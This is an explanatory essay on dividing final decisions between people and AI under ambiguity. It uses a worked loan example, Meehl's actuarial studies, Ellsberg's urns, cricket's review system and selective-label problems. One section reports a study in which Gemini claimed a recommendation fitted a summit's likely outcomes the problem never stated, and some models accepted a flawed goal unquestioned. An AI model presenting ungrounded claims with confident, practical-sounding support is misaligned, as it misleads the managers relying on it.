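# Who makes the final decision, people or AI, when a case is ambiguous and the outcome is not yet known

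## The parts of a decision and the question of who has the last word

Many decisions have to be made before anyone can know whether they were right. A bank lends before it knows whether the borrower will repay, and a parole board releases a prisoner before it knows whether he will offend again. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help with many such decisions. Often the system estimates how likely each result is, and a person makes the final decision, which takes effect unless someone later reverses it. People disagree about whether this is a good way to divide the work, especially when a case is ambiguous, meaning that no single agreed probability captures the uncertainty or that the right answer is itself in dispute. Psychologists were already having a version of this argument in the 1950s, over whether a simple formula should overrule an experienced clinician.

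### What goes into a decision

A decision involves several tasks, which different parties can do. Measurement estimates how things stand now, such as the size of a tumour on a scan. Prediction estimates something not yet known, usually as a probability. The two overlap slightly, since whether a tumour is malignant is a fact about the present but remains unknown until the biopsy. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call both "prediction" and distinguish them from judgement, which means deciding how good or bad each possible result would be, and therefore what to do in response to a prediction.

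Agrawal and his co-authors give the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. The bank would approve a payment it knew was honest and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also needs to know the costs of turning away an honest customer and of letting a thief through, which an estimate of the probability of fraud doesn't include. The decision-maker picks the action x that gives the highest average of u(x, θ), where θ is the true state of the world, u is the payoff, and the average is weighted by the probability of each θ given the evidence. Prediction supplies the probabilities, while u comes from judgement. Textbook decision theory takes u as given, but Agrawal and his co-authors assume that working it out takes time and effort and that only a human can do it. Their reason for the second assumption, given in 2019, was that AI had no way to infer what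 people value beyond some rudimentary experiments, but the model itself doesn't establish that a human is needed.

The final decision follows judgement. The outcome is whatever happens after the decision that shows, fully or in part, whether it was right.

AI commonly does the measuring and predicting in a decision. Agrawal and colleagues say that the recent advances in AI were all advances in prediction. Either software or a person may then act on the prediction. In a self-driving vehicle, the software collects the data, predicts what is around it and acts without a person's involvement. Image recognition software may only produce an estimate and leave a doctor to act on it. A radiology system of the kind they describe might give a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being there at all. Someone still has to judge how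 harmful an unnecessary biopsy would be and how harmful it would be to leave a cancer untreated. Agrawal and colleagues leave open who should make that judgment, since a specialist radiologist may not be the person best placed to know.

### A loan at 0.82

One small example will serve throughout. A lender gains 10 if a borrower repays a loan and loses 40 if the borrower does not. If it refuses the loan it gains and loses nothing. Writing p for the probability of repayment, the lender can expect to make

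10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 40/50, or 0.80. An applicant comes in, and the AI's estimate is 0.82.

So the lender should make the loan, but the margin is small. At a probability of 0.82, the loan is worth 1 on average. If the true probability is 0.78, it is worth −1, and few people would claim they could detect a difference of four percentage points from an applicant's file.

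The threshold comes from judgement alone. Suppose the lender decides that a default costs it 50, once it counts the staff time spent chasing the debt. The threshold becomes 50/60, about 0.83, so the lender should now refuse the same applicant, whose estimate is still 0.82. Two people who accept that estimate can therefore still disagree about the loan, and a better prediction will not settle their disagreement.

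The lender learns the outcome after two years, and only if it grants the loan. Researchers call the missing outcomes of refused loans a problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the parallel case of a judge who refuses bail and so never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. If the AI is calibrated, meaning that its predictions come true as often as stated, about 18 of every 100 loans that it gives a 0.82 chance of repayment will default, even if granting them was sound.

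### Ways to divide the work

The lender can arrange matters in at least five ways. The cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.90 in the third row are only for illustration.

| Division | What happens to the applicant at 0.82 | If the loan officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | The officer reads the file and never sees the 0.82 | No loan |
| The person decides with AI advice | The officer sees the 0.82 and grants or refuses | No loan |
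| The AI decides clear cases and refers the rest | The AI grants above 0.90 and refuses below 0.70, so this file goes to the officer | No loan for this applicant, but clear cases go through |
| The AI decides subject to a veto | The AI grants the loan, and the officer has a day to stop it | The loan goes out |
| The AI decides alone | The AI grants the loan | The loan goes out |

The last column matters more than it might seem. An officer with advice and an officer with a veto see the same number, and both can go against it (an override, in the first case). But an officer who is too busy or timid to act blocks the loan when the AI only advises, and lets it through when the officer has a veto. With a veto, the AI's choice takes effect unless somebody intervenes, so the AI makes the final decision and the person can reverse it.

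An arrangement may also work differently from what its name suggests. An officer who signs whatever the AI recommends has formal but not real authority to decide, and her lender has in practice moved from the second row to the last.

Referral, which the technical literature calls deferral, seems like the natural compromise. It sends the ambiguous cases to people, and whether that is wise depends on whether people judge those cases any better than AI does. Evidence on that question goes back a long way.

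### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence, the man's age and whether he had ever held a job, gave one point for each factor in a man's favour, and added up the points. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the results. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one went back to crime. Of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also had the opinions of prison psychiatrists. When one of them expected a man to violate his parole he was right 30% of the time, and another was right 51% of the time. The tally was right 51% of the time, and it gave an answer for every man, where the psychiatrists left a good many undecided. (At predicting who would succeed, the two methods were close. Recht's figures put the tally just ahead,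 while Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, put the psychiatrists slightly ahead.)

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 studies comparing clinical with statistical prediction in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He used "clinical" to mean an expert's own judgment and "statistical" to mean a rule based on how often things had happened in the past. The statistical method was at least as accurate as the expert in every study, or in all but one by Meehl's own scoring.

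Meehl compared ways of combining facts, and he had no objection to experts gathering them. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia in which a formula used simple arithmetic to predict remission. Its 30 inputs were ratings that people had made from social histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them very impressionistic. The formula identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%.

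Later reviews found much the same. Grove and Meehl report on 136 studies covering medical diagnosis, parole, job success and business bankruptcy. Eight studies favoured the expert. The rest divided about evenly between near-ties and clear wins for the formula, a clear win being a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which experts reliably did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions, and Recht reports that 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinician.

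If anything, the experts had an advantage in the comparison, because in most of the 136 studies they had all the information the formula had and more. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicting the grades of new college students could use an interview, personality scores and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation using only an aptitude test and the school record predicted women's grades as accurately as the counsellors did, and men's grades more accurately.

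Meehl's best-known example nonetheless favours the clinician. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the probability near zero, while the table will still give 90%. Similarly, the lender's officer might hear on the radio that the applicant's employer closed this morning, after the AI had calculated its 0.82 from last month's file.

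Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he replied that we can count how often they are right when they claim a case is different. If the table still has the better record on those cases, we should follow it and ignore the expert. His book therefore ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word." His reply is hard to fault when the outcomes become known. But the lender has to wait two years for an outcome, and when an officer overrides the AI to refuse a loan, there is never an outcome to check.

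Recht thinks that the result is less surprising than it looks, and his argument is short enough to give. Take all the applicants whose files contain the same data, and let q be the fraction of them who repay. Anyone who has only the file must give them all the same prediction p. Score each prediction by the squared gap between p and what happened (1 for repayment, 0 for default), so that a low score is good. The average score for the group is

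q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and this is lowest when p equals q. With q at 0.82, a forecaster who answers 0.82 every time averages 0.148, and one who answers 0.90 averages 0.154. So the best possible forecast is simply the group's rate, and a method that estimates such rates well is bound to do well. Other scoring rules may call for a different answer, but it still depends only on the rate. Once everyone has agreed to score by averages, Recht says, the rules of the contest have already picked the winner.

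This hardly undercuts Meehl for a lender with thousands of loans, because the lender depends on the average result, though applicants may care more about what happens to them. It does show how much Meehl's result assumes. There must be a short list of possible outcomes, the facts must be in a form that a machine can read (far more are now than in 1954), and the future must resemble the past. Recht notes that statistical rules go stale quickly without upkeep. The proof also doesn't cover the broken leg, because the person who knows about it has information that isn't in the file.

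### The slide from 1979

The other famous argument about who has the last word is about accountability, not accuracy. It comes from a page of IBM training material that begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and then forbids computers to make management decisions.

The page is often quoted, but its history is poorly documented. According to Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, someone found it among their father's work papers, and it probably first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for the presentation several times without finding it, so the date of 1979 seems to rest on the word of the person who posted it. IBM's website nevertheless quotes the line as the epigraph to Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*, which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual". The article is less strict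 than its epigraph. A consultant whom Bonderud interviews considers loans issued by AI fairly low in stakes because the worst that can happen is a default and a legal bill, whereas a mistake with hospital queues could kill someone.

The slide's argument does not depend on how good the computer is. Even if a machine were right about every loan, nobody could hold it to account, so the rule would still bar it from deciding. The slide and Meehl's studies therefore do not contradict each other. Someone who accepts both will conclude that the AI should estimate the probability and a person should answer for the loan, which is roughly how many organisations work. This works smoothly as long as the person agrees with the estimate. When the officer sees the 0.82 and wants to refuse, either the officer's judgement or the estimate has to prevail, and nobody will know for two years, if ever, which was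 right.

Should people keep the last word in cases like that one? If they should for now, what would have to happen before the lender gave it to the AI? In either case, what do lenders and the makers of AI systems tell the applicant and the regulator about who decided?

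## What makes a case ambiguous

A loan officer could find the applicant at 0.82 hard to decide on for several reasons. The estimate is close to the threshold, but it might also be based on very few past borrowers or on an incorrect payslip. People call all of these ambiguity, but they need different remedies, and a lender that treats them the same may spend a lot on data that cannot help.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the probabilities (as with dice), from uncertainty, where we don't. Many economists now call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. In everyday speech, people call cases of both kinds ambiguous, along with some other cases.

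| Source of difficulty | How it looks for the loan | Would more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | Everyone accepts 0.82, and the threshold is 0.80 | Only new facts about this applicant would |
| Probability range | The evidence supports anything from 0.70 to 0.90 | Usually, if the lender can watch more borrowers like this one |
| Measurement error | The stated income is wrong, or the records count some bad loans as repaid | More of the same data won't, but a better measurement will |
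| Expert disagreement | Two underwriters disagree about whether the applicant's business is "sound" | No, if nothing could ever show either of them wrong |
| Unstated objective | Nobody at the bank has settled how bad a default is | No, because somebody has to decide |

### What data can and cannot fix

A close call is strictly a matter of risk, and a wrong decision loses less than it seems to. Refusing an applicant with a 0.82 chance of repaying gives up an average gain of 1. A thousand more records of the same kind would only confirm the 0.82, but a new fact might separate applicants who are more likely to repay from those who are less likely. Suppose half of these applicants have a second income and repay 94% of the time, while the other half repay 70% of the time. If the lender asks about second incomes and lends only to applicants who have one, its average gain per applicant rises from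 1 to 3.5.

The range around an estimate is often wide because there are too few cases. If 41 of 50 similar borrowers repaid, the rate is 0.82, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.71 to 0.93. If 4,100 of 5,000 repaid, it is about 0.81 to 0.83. More records help only while new borrowers resemble the old ones. A lender can't learn much about repayment during a recession from records made before it, however many there are.

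Measurement error in the applicant's file may do less harm than one would expect, because an AI that learned from files with equally unreliable incomes already allows for this in its estimates. Errors in the recorded outcomes are worse. Suppose the lender counts 82 of every 100 loans as repaid, but four of those 82 were bad loans that it rolled over into new ones. The true repayment rate is then 0.78, and each loan loses 1 on average. Yet the AI's estimate of 0.82 will look perfectly calibrated, because the lender checks it against the same faulty records.

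*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of this problem. Often nobody directly observes what people care about, such as medical need or job performance, so the model predicts a stand-in, such as the cost of care or a supervisor's review. More records of cost will make the AI better at predicting cost, but not necessarily medical need. The paper links such stand-ins to unwarranted firings of teachers and unequal access to medical care. Guerdan and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of experiments on people working with AI examine the issue.

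They separate this from what other researchers call omitted payoffs, which are things people care about that the predicted quantity leaves out. The unstated objective is a case of omitted payoffs. For example, a lender that hasn't settled whether a default costs it 40 or 50 cannot find the answer in its repayment records.

### Ellsberg's urns

A range of probabilities may not call for any special treatment. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, a standard foundation for decision theory, imply that a rational person acts as if she had a single probability for every event. On that view, the lender should act on its best guess within the range. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known counterexample in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

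One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in undisclosed proportions. A player chooses an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people prefer the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. Let r be the probability that a player with these preferences assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Her preference when betting on red implies that r is below 0.5. Her preference when betting on black implies that 1 − r is below 0.5, so r is above 0.5. No number can be both, so she isn't acting on any single probability.

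She may be making a mistake. If she tosses a fair coin to pick the colour and then draws from the unknown urn, her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn holds, the same as with the known urn. This argument seems right for urns, but it doesn't apply to the loan, because the lender can't bet on the opposite outcome. Tossing a coin to decide whether to lend would only halve the unknown probability.

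In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the cautious preference a precise form. Their decision-maker has a set C of probabilities where Savage's has one. She works out the expected payoff of each action x under the least favourable probability in C, and picks the action that does best on that test:

choose x to maximise the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(x, θ)].

Economists call this rule maxmin. If C contains every possible mixture of balls, a bet on either colour has no chance of winning in the worst case when the ball comes from the unknown urn, but an even chance when it comes from the known urn. The rule therefore favours the known urn for bets on either colour, which matches both of Ellsberg's preferences.

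### A loan between 0.70 and 0.90

Lending is worth 50p − 40, and refusing is worth 0. If p could be anything from 0.70 to 0.90, the loan is worth between −5 and +5. A lender who follows maxmin compares −5 with 0 and refuses. Another lender with the same file and payoffs, who trusts the 0.82 estimate, expects +1 and lends.

Maxmin is an extreme attitude, and an older rule, usually credited to Leonid Hurwicz, allows milder ones. It puts a weight a on the worst case and 1 − a on the best, so that lending is worth

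−5a + 5(1 − a) = 5 − 10a.

The lender should lend if a is below one half and refuse if it is above. Trusting the 0.82 amounts to setting a at 0.4. Repayment data can narrow the range, but they can't determine what a should be while there is still a range. Somebody has to choose that attitude, much as somebody has to say what a default costs. This could be the officer with the file, or the bank's board could choose a once and have software apply it to everyone. Then at least the decision wouldn't depend on whether an applicant got a bold officer or a timid one.

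A lender with thousands of loans can average out risk, but not uncertainty about the probability of repayment itself. If the true probability is 0.82 and borrowers' fortunes are independent, a thousand loans will earn about 1,000, give or take roughly 600. But if all thousand borrowers share one unknown probability between 0.70 and 0.90, the expected result is anywhere from a loss of 5,000 to a gain of 5,000. Making more of these loans only increases the possible loss and the possible gain.

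There are still good reasons to be wary of maxmin. It uses only the lowest repayment probability in the range, so a lender would still refuse if the range ran from 0.70 to 0.99. Someone also has to decide which probabilities belong in the range, and a cautious enough analyst can usually find a model that produces 0.70. A lender who refuses all applicants with this range never learns whether they would have repaid, so the range never narrows.

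### When specialists disagree about an image

If two radiologists read the same scan differently and a biopsy will show who is right, their disagreement is only a reason to be less sure of either reading. Many disagreements over medical images can't be settled this way. For example, three of five eye specialists might grade the damage in a photograph of a retina as mild, while two grade it as moderate. Because the boundary between mild and moderate is a convention, no later test will show which grade is correct.

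Anyone training an AI on the photograph has to label it, and might reasonably use the majority's grade. The AI might then give "mild" a probability of 0.6, which could be well calibrated in the sense that 60% of specialists would agree. But that probability is a forecast of opinion. Guerdan and colleagues list human annotations, such as whether a comment seems toxic, separately from future events and from facts. Consulting 500 specialists would measure the split more precisely without making either grade correct. An AI that always sided with the majority would be more accurate than a specialist in the minority only in the sense that more of her colleagues agree with it.

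Sometimes it would help to ask a different question, such as whether this patient will lose her sight within five years if nobody treats her. That question has an answer, and it may be what the doctors cared about all along. If so, the grade is a stand-in, and the dispute over it is partly about how to measure her risk of losing her sight.

### Umpire's call

In cricket the problem is nearly the reverse, because the question is clear but nobody ever sees the answer. Roughly, a batter is out "leg before wicket" if the ball hits his leg and would otherwise have hit the wicket, the three upright stumps behind him with two small bails on top. The ball never reaches the wicket because his leg is in the way. In matches with a review system, cameras track the ball and software projects the rest of its path. A player who disputes the umpire's decision can ask a third umpire, who watches off the field,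 to review it.

The England and Wales Cricket Board's *Decision Review System* (2026) sets out the procedure. The software reports "Hitting" if the centre of the ball would have struck within the outline of the wicket, "Umpire's Call" if only an outer part of the ball would have touched it, and "Missing" if the ball would have missed. A "not out" decision changes only if the report is Hitting, and an "out" decision only if it is Missing. On Umpire's Call the original decision stands, so two balls with the same projection can have opposite results if the umpire's original decisions differed.

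The margin is only a loose allowance for error in the projection, though its defenders usually justify it that way. It is half a ball wide, about 3.6 cm, and lies entirely on the hitting side. An "out" is overturned if the projected ball misses the wicket by a millimetre, while a "not out" stands even if nearly half the ball is projected to hit. If the projection is equally likely to err in either direction, a ball inside the margin would more likely than not have hit the wicket, so letting a "not out" stand favours the umpire's judgement over the projection. Perhaps the umpire's view adds enough information to justify that, but the rule applies whether or not it does.

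Other rules correspond more closely to the likely error in the prediction. If the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps, a "not out" decision stands even when the software reports Hitting. If the ball reached the batter without bouncing but would have bounced before the wicket, the software has no data to predict its height, so the on-field umpire judges the height. However, the ECB also applies Umpire's Call to the point where the ball struck the batter, which the cameras record directly and which needs no prediction.

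In cricket, the third umpire "must not give answers conveying likelihoods or probabilities". The same ban appears in an older protocol, the International Cricket Council's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*. If the third umpire can't reach a high degree of confidence that the decision should change, he reports that the replays are inconclusive, and the on-field umpire's original decision stands by default.

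The default also depends on boundaries that officials can change. In 2021, as The Quint reported, an ICC committee raised the top of the target zone to make the margin the same for height and width. In 2025 the ICC redrew the zone as the actual outline of the stumps and bails. Changes like these can reclassify a ball from Umpire's Call to Hitting without any new information about its path.

Better cameras would reduce the error, and engineers can test projections on balls that pass the batter untouched. In one such check, in June 2016, the projection showed a ball from Josh Hazlewood to AB de Villiers passing over the wicket, when it had actually hit the wicket and bowled him. But when a ball hits the batter's leg, nobody can see where it would have gone, just as nobody can see whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank refused.

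### Whether language models notice

Managers often face problems that are ambiguous because somebody has left something unsaid. A language model could in principle notice this and ask. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since had successors. The study used 30 business problems, each with three planted ambiguities from four types: missing context or an unknown future event, a vague term, a conflict between instructions, and wording with two readings. In one problem, a company is about to launch an AI companion. Its constitution forbids features that create psychological dependency, but an investor wants people to use the product as much as possible every day. The launch also depends on the outcome of a coming summit,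 and the product must achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined.

Each model had to name the three types present. Gemini's answers were right 96% of the time, Claude's 92%, GPT's 88% and DeepSeek's 83%. Three of the four types were always present and the models had to give exactly three answers, so they only had to identify the absent type. A model that guessed would score 75% on average and could not score below 67%, which makes these scores less impressive. The percentages imply that Gemini identified the absent type in 26 of the 30 problems and DeepSeek in 15, compared with seven or eight for guessing.

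The models also had a prompt with definitions and examples, and every problem contained ambiguities. So they can classify ambiguities fairly well when told to look for them. The test couldn't measure whether they would notice an ambiguity unprompted or wrongly flag a clear problem as ambiguous. All four did worst on wording that could be read two ways, and DeepSeek caught only 55% of those ambiguities.

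Ozturk Birim and colleagues then asked three management academics to answer clarifying questions that Gemini had written. Someone in charge can resolve vague terms and conflicting instructions by answering a question. For the summit, though, the clarified version stated what the coming regulations would restrict, which a real manager might have no way of knowing.

Gemini recommended a decision for each problem with all three ambiguities, with one left, and with none. Claude scored the answers from 1 to 5. When all the ambiguities were removed, the score for respecting the problem's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but the score for "actionability", or how ready the plan was to carry out, did not change significantly. For the AI companion, Gemini recommended the same option with and without the ambiguities. In the ambiguous version, it wrote that this option fitted the summit's likely outcomes,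 although the problem gave no information about them.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues worry that managers will mistake a practical tone for solid grounding. The worry is reasonable, though this is thin evidence for it. Their instructions told Gemini to give a definitive choice, which discouraged it from replying that the problem was unclear. Actionability isn't the same thing as stated confidence either, and Claude's scores for it did not correlate significantly with those of 16 practising managers. (The managers hardly agreed among themselves. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was 0.16, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation, although most of them gave high marks throughout, which left little to agree about.)

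A smaller test used one problem for each of three kinds of flawed instruction. In one problem, the product was meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, but management defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Claude objected to this definition, and the other three models accepted it.

### What a probability leaves out

Even if an AI attaches a calibrated probability to each answer, a probability of 0.5 does not reliably show that a case is ambiguous. With Ellsberg's urns, a sensible forecaster might give red a probability of 0.5 in both, after counting the balls in one and knowing nothing about the mix in the other. Both forecasts could be calibrated, because calibration is measured over many predictions, and red will come up half the time over many unknown urns if whoever fills them favours neither colour.

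The difference appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone draws ten balls from the known urn, putting each one back, and all ten are red. The probability of red on the next draw is still 0.5. After ten reds drawn the same way from the unknown urn, it should be about 0.9 if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

An AI therefore has to report more than a probability to show a range. It could give the range itself, the number of comparable past cases, or how far a few new cases would move the estimate. Engineers can estimate the range roughly by training several models on different samples of the data. If the models put the applicant at 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90, the lender knows not to rely too heavily on 0.82. Close agreement is less informative, because models trained on records that count bad loans as repaid will all give the same wrong figure. The spread of the estimates also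 can't show whether the bank has settled what a default costs.

If a lender's AI refers cases to an officer when the estimated chance of repayment is near the approval threshold, the officer will get cases where little is at stake on average. If an unusual applicant resembles only 20 past borrowers, 19 of whom repaid, the AI will estimate a 0.95 chance of repayment and decide the case itself, although 20 borrowers are too few to rule out a true rate below 0.80.

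## Comparing people with AI when outcomes are missing

Paul Meehl settled disputes between experts and formulas by counting how often each had been right. A lender might score its officers and its AI the same way on past applications, then leave the final decision to whichever was more accurate. But it would need a result for every application, and that result would have to be something the lender cares about and that its own decision didn't cause. Records of loans, bail hearings and hospital stays rarely meet all of these conditions.

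### Late results

Other organizations also wait two years for an outcome, as the lender does. In a 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested models on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days of the call. In that time, the lender may have replaced its AI and half of its officers, and interest rates may have doubled, so it will learn only which party was better two years earlier.

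Scoring decisions before the loans end doesn't help much. A default in the third month is known right away, but a borrower who pays on time could still default until the loan ends. If the lender scores only the settled cases after six months, nearly all of them will be defaults. It could count missed payments instead, but some borrowers miss one and catch up, and others pay promptly for a year and then lose their jobs. This is still the easiest of the problems, because the outcome eventually becomes known.

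### Decisions that change the outcome

Many patients who reach hospital after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support before anyone knows if the patient will wake. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether he would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether continued treatment would have worked, because treatment was limited or another crisis, such as multiple organ failure, intervened.

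Researchers have often recorded a poor outcome for patients like these. An AI trained on such records largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support. If doctors have always withdrawn it from patients with a certain brain-wave pattern, and all of those patients died, the AI will estimate that the next such patient has almost no chance of recovery. The doctors then withdraw support, and the patient dies as predicted. Specialists in resuscitation call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Both the doctors and the AI would appear perfectly accurate on these patients even if a third of them could have woken up.

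Records can also make a correct decision look wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that when a child-welfare hotline worker sends a social worker to a child's home, the visit may itself make the child safer. If the hotline worker correctly sees a danger and the visit removes it, her decision is recorded as a false alarm. A lender has the same problem when it phones doubtful borrowers before each payment is due, since some of them will repay because of the call.

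For the same reason, an accurate prediction may not help anyone. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give two examples from education in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Schools in Wisconsin used a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, and an observational study suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' outcomes. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Measuring what acting on a prediction achieves requires a comparison like the trial's, between students who had the programme and similar students who didn't.

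### Arrests and medical bills

No complete record exists of who reoffends, so researchers commonly use arrests instead. Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two districts, and 200 from each district reoffend. The police catch half of the reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records show 100 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. An AI that predicts arrests well will rate defendants from the first district as twice as risky. A judge who treats the two districts alike will be right about reoffending but will score worse than the AI when arrests are the measure.

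*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* used convictions instead, on the ground that a court has at least established guilt. This excludes people whom the police arrested wrongly, but it also excludes every crime that nobody detected. Nor would it correct the comparison between the two districts. If courts convict the same share of those arrested in each, the first will still appear twice as dangerous.

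Medical costs can be a misleading measure of medical need in a similar way. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients in the United States often cost considerably less than white patients with similar needs, as De-Arteaga and colleagues recount in their 2021 paper. An AI that uses predicted cost to decide who gets extra care may therefore put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

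Comparing people with AI on a proxy favours the AI. When the proxy is cost, the AI has been trained to predict cost, while the doctor is judging the illness. Guerdan and colleagues object that research on people working with AI typically makes this sort of comparison and calls the proxy "ground truth". They also note that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise her costs while improving her health, which makes good care look like a bad result. These problems don't show that doctors would do better on the real outcome, but they do mean that the AI's advantage on the proxy may not carry over to it.

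### A thousand applications

With selective labels, the lender has no outcome for the loans it refused. An AI that trains on loan records learns how often approved applicants with a given file repaid. If officers turned down unreliable applicants after an interview, those applicants may be worse risks than their files suggest.

Suppose the lender received 1,000 applications. Its officers granted 600, and 540 of those borrowers (90%) repaid. The AI would have granted 700. The table sorts the applications by what the officers decided and what the AI would have decided.

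| Officers | AI | Applications | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | 550 | 505 |
| Grant | Refuse | 50 | 35 |
| Refuse | Grant | 150 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 250 | Unknown |

If none of the 150 would have repaid, the AI's repayment rate is 505/700, or 72%. If all of them would have, it is 655/700, or 94%. The officers' 90% lies inside that range, so the lender cannot tell whether the AI's rate is higher or lower.

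Someone selling the AI could leave out the applicants with no outcome and report that 505 of 550 borrowers repaid, or 92%. That figure covers only loans that the officers also approved, so it doesn't show that the AI did better than 90%.

The number of the 150 who would have to repay for the AI to do better than the officers depends on what the lender counts. The AI needs 126 to beat the officers' repayment rate. It needs 116 to earn more than they did, at 10 for a repaid loan and −40 for a default. It needs only 86 to make more correct decisions, if every mistake counts as equally bad. The 250 that both refuse don't affect any of these comparisons. So if 100 of the 150 would have repaid, the AI makes more correct decisions than the officers but earns less.

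### Ways to narrow the range

Econometricians call this approach partial identification. They report every answer that fits the data and see how much each extra assumption narrows the range. Some of these assumptions are much more believable than others.

One method uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose the lender has a second, more lenient team of officers, and a computer assigns applications to the two teams at random. The second team also receives 1,000 applications, of which the AI would again grant 700. The team grants 640 of those 700, and 580 of these borrowers repay while 60 default. The lender doesn't know whether the other 60 applicants would have repaid, so the AI's repayment rate is between 83%, if none of them would have, and 91%, if all of them would have.

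The range is less than half as wide as before, but it still includes 90%. The method requires the two teams to receive similar applicants, which random assignment ensures, and to treat borrowers alike afterwards. If the more lenient team also chases late payments harder, its results are less informative about the first team's applicants. The method also cannot remove all the uncertainty as long as even the most lenient team refuses some applicants.

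We can get a single answer if we make the much stronger assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded data, those the officers refused would have repaid as often as those they accepted. If 84% of accepted applicants with files like those of the 150 repaid, then 126 of the 150 would have repaid, and the AI does better on every measure above, though only slightly on the repayment rate.

Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and in a comparison of officers with an AI it comes close to assuming the answer. The usual argument for letting officers decide is that they notice things that aren't in the file. If they do, the people they refused are worse risks than their files suggest, and the assumption makes the AI look better than it is.

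A lender can relax this assumption gradually. The AI's decisions still earn at least as much as the officers' if the refused applicants would have repaid 77% of the time. To reverse the result, what the officers noticed would have to account for a difference of more than seven percentage points in the repayment rate. The lender may have some idea whether that is plausible, perhaps from how well its interviews predict defaults among the borrowers it accepted.

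Some refused applicants have no accepted counterpart. In their 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Collecting more records there would not show how such defendants behave after release. A model can extrapolate from other defendants, but nobody can check its predictions for these ones.

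### Agreement among experts

For such cases, the same paper proposes using the experts' agreement as a substitute for the missing outcome. A model first estimates how likely experts are to make the decision that reveals the outcome. If that probability is below a cut-off (5% in the experiments), the researchers record what the experts evidently expected as if it had happened. For example, if a lender's officers almost always refuse applicants in the middle of bankruptcy, the lender would record those applicants as defaults.

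De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) extend the method to records in which a single expert handled each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then check whether a confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many experts or of only one or two. In the hotline data, they found children whom call workers treated as high risk but a model trained on removals from home had missed. Those children might need help without needing to leave their families. Including the workers' agreement made the model significantly more precise on such cases.

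All of this assumes that experts who agree are right. As the paper acknowledges, they may instead share a mistake or a prejudice, and the data alone can't show which is the case. For example, loan officers who all avoid lending in the same neighbourhood will agree with one another whether or not its residents would repay.

Agreement among experts may be reasonable to train an AI on, but it can't be used to judge whether the AI or the experts make better decisions. For example, if a lender records unanimous refusals as defaults, an AI that would have granted those loans is counted as wrong, whether or not the applicants would have repaid.

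Shen and colleagues used experts' opinions more cautiously. For each of the 1,429 patients without a usable outcome, three to five specialists had reviewed a summary and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive had treatment continued. Shen and colleagues treated these estimates as evidence of what experts believe. They scored each model separately on accuracy for patients with known outcomes and on agreement with the specialists for the rest.

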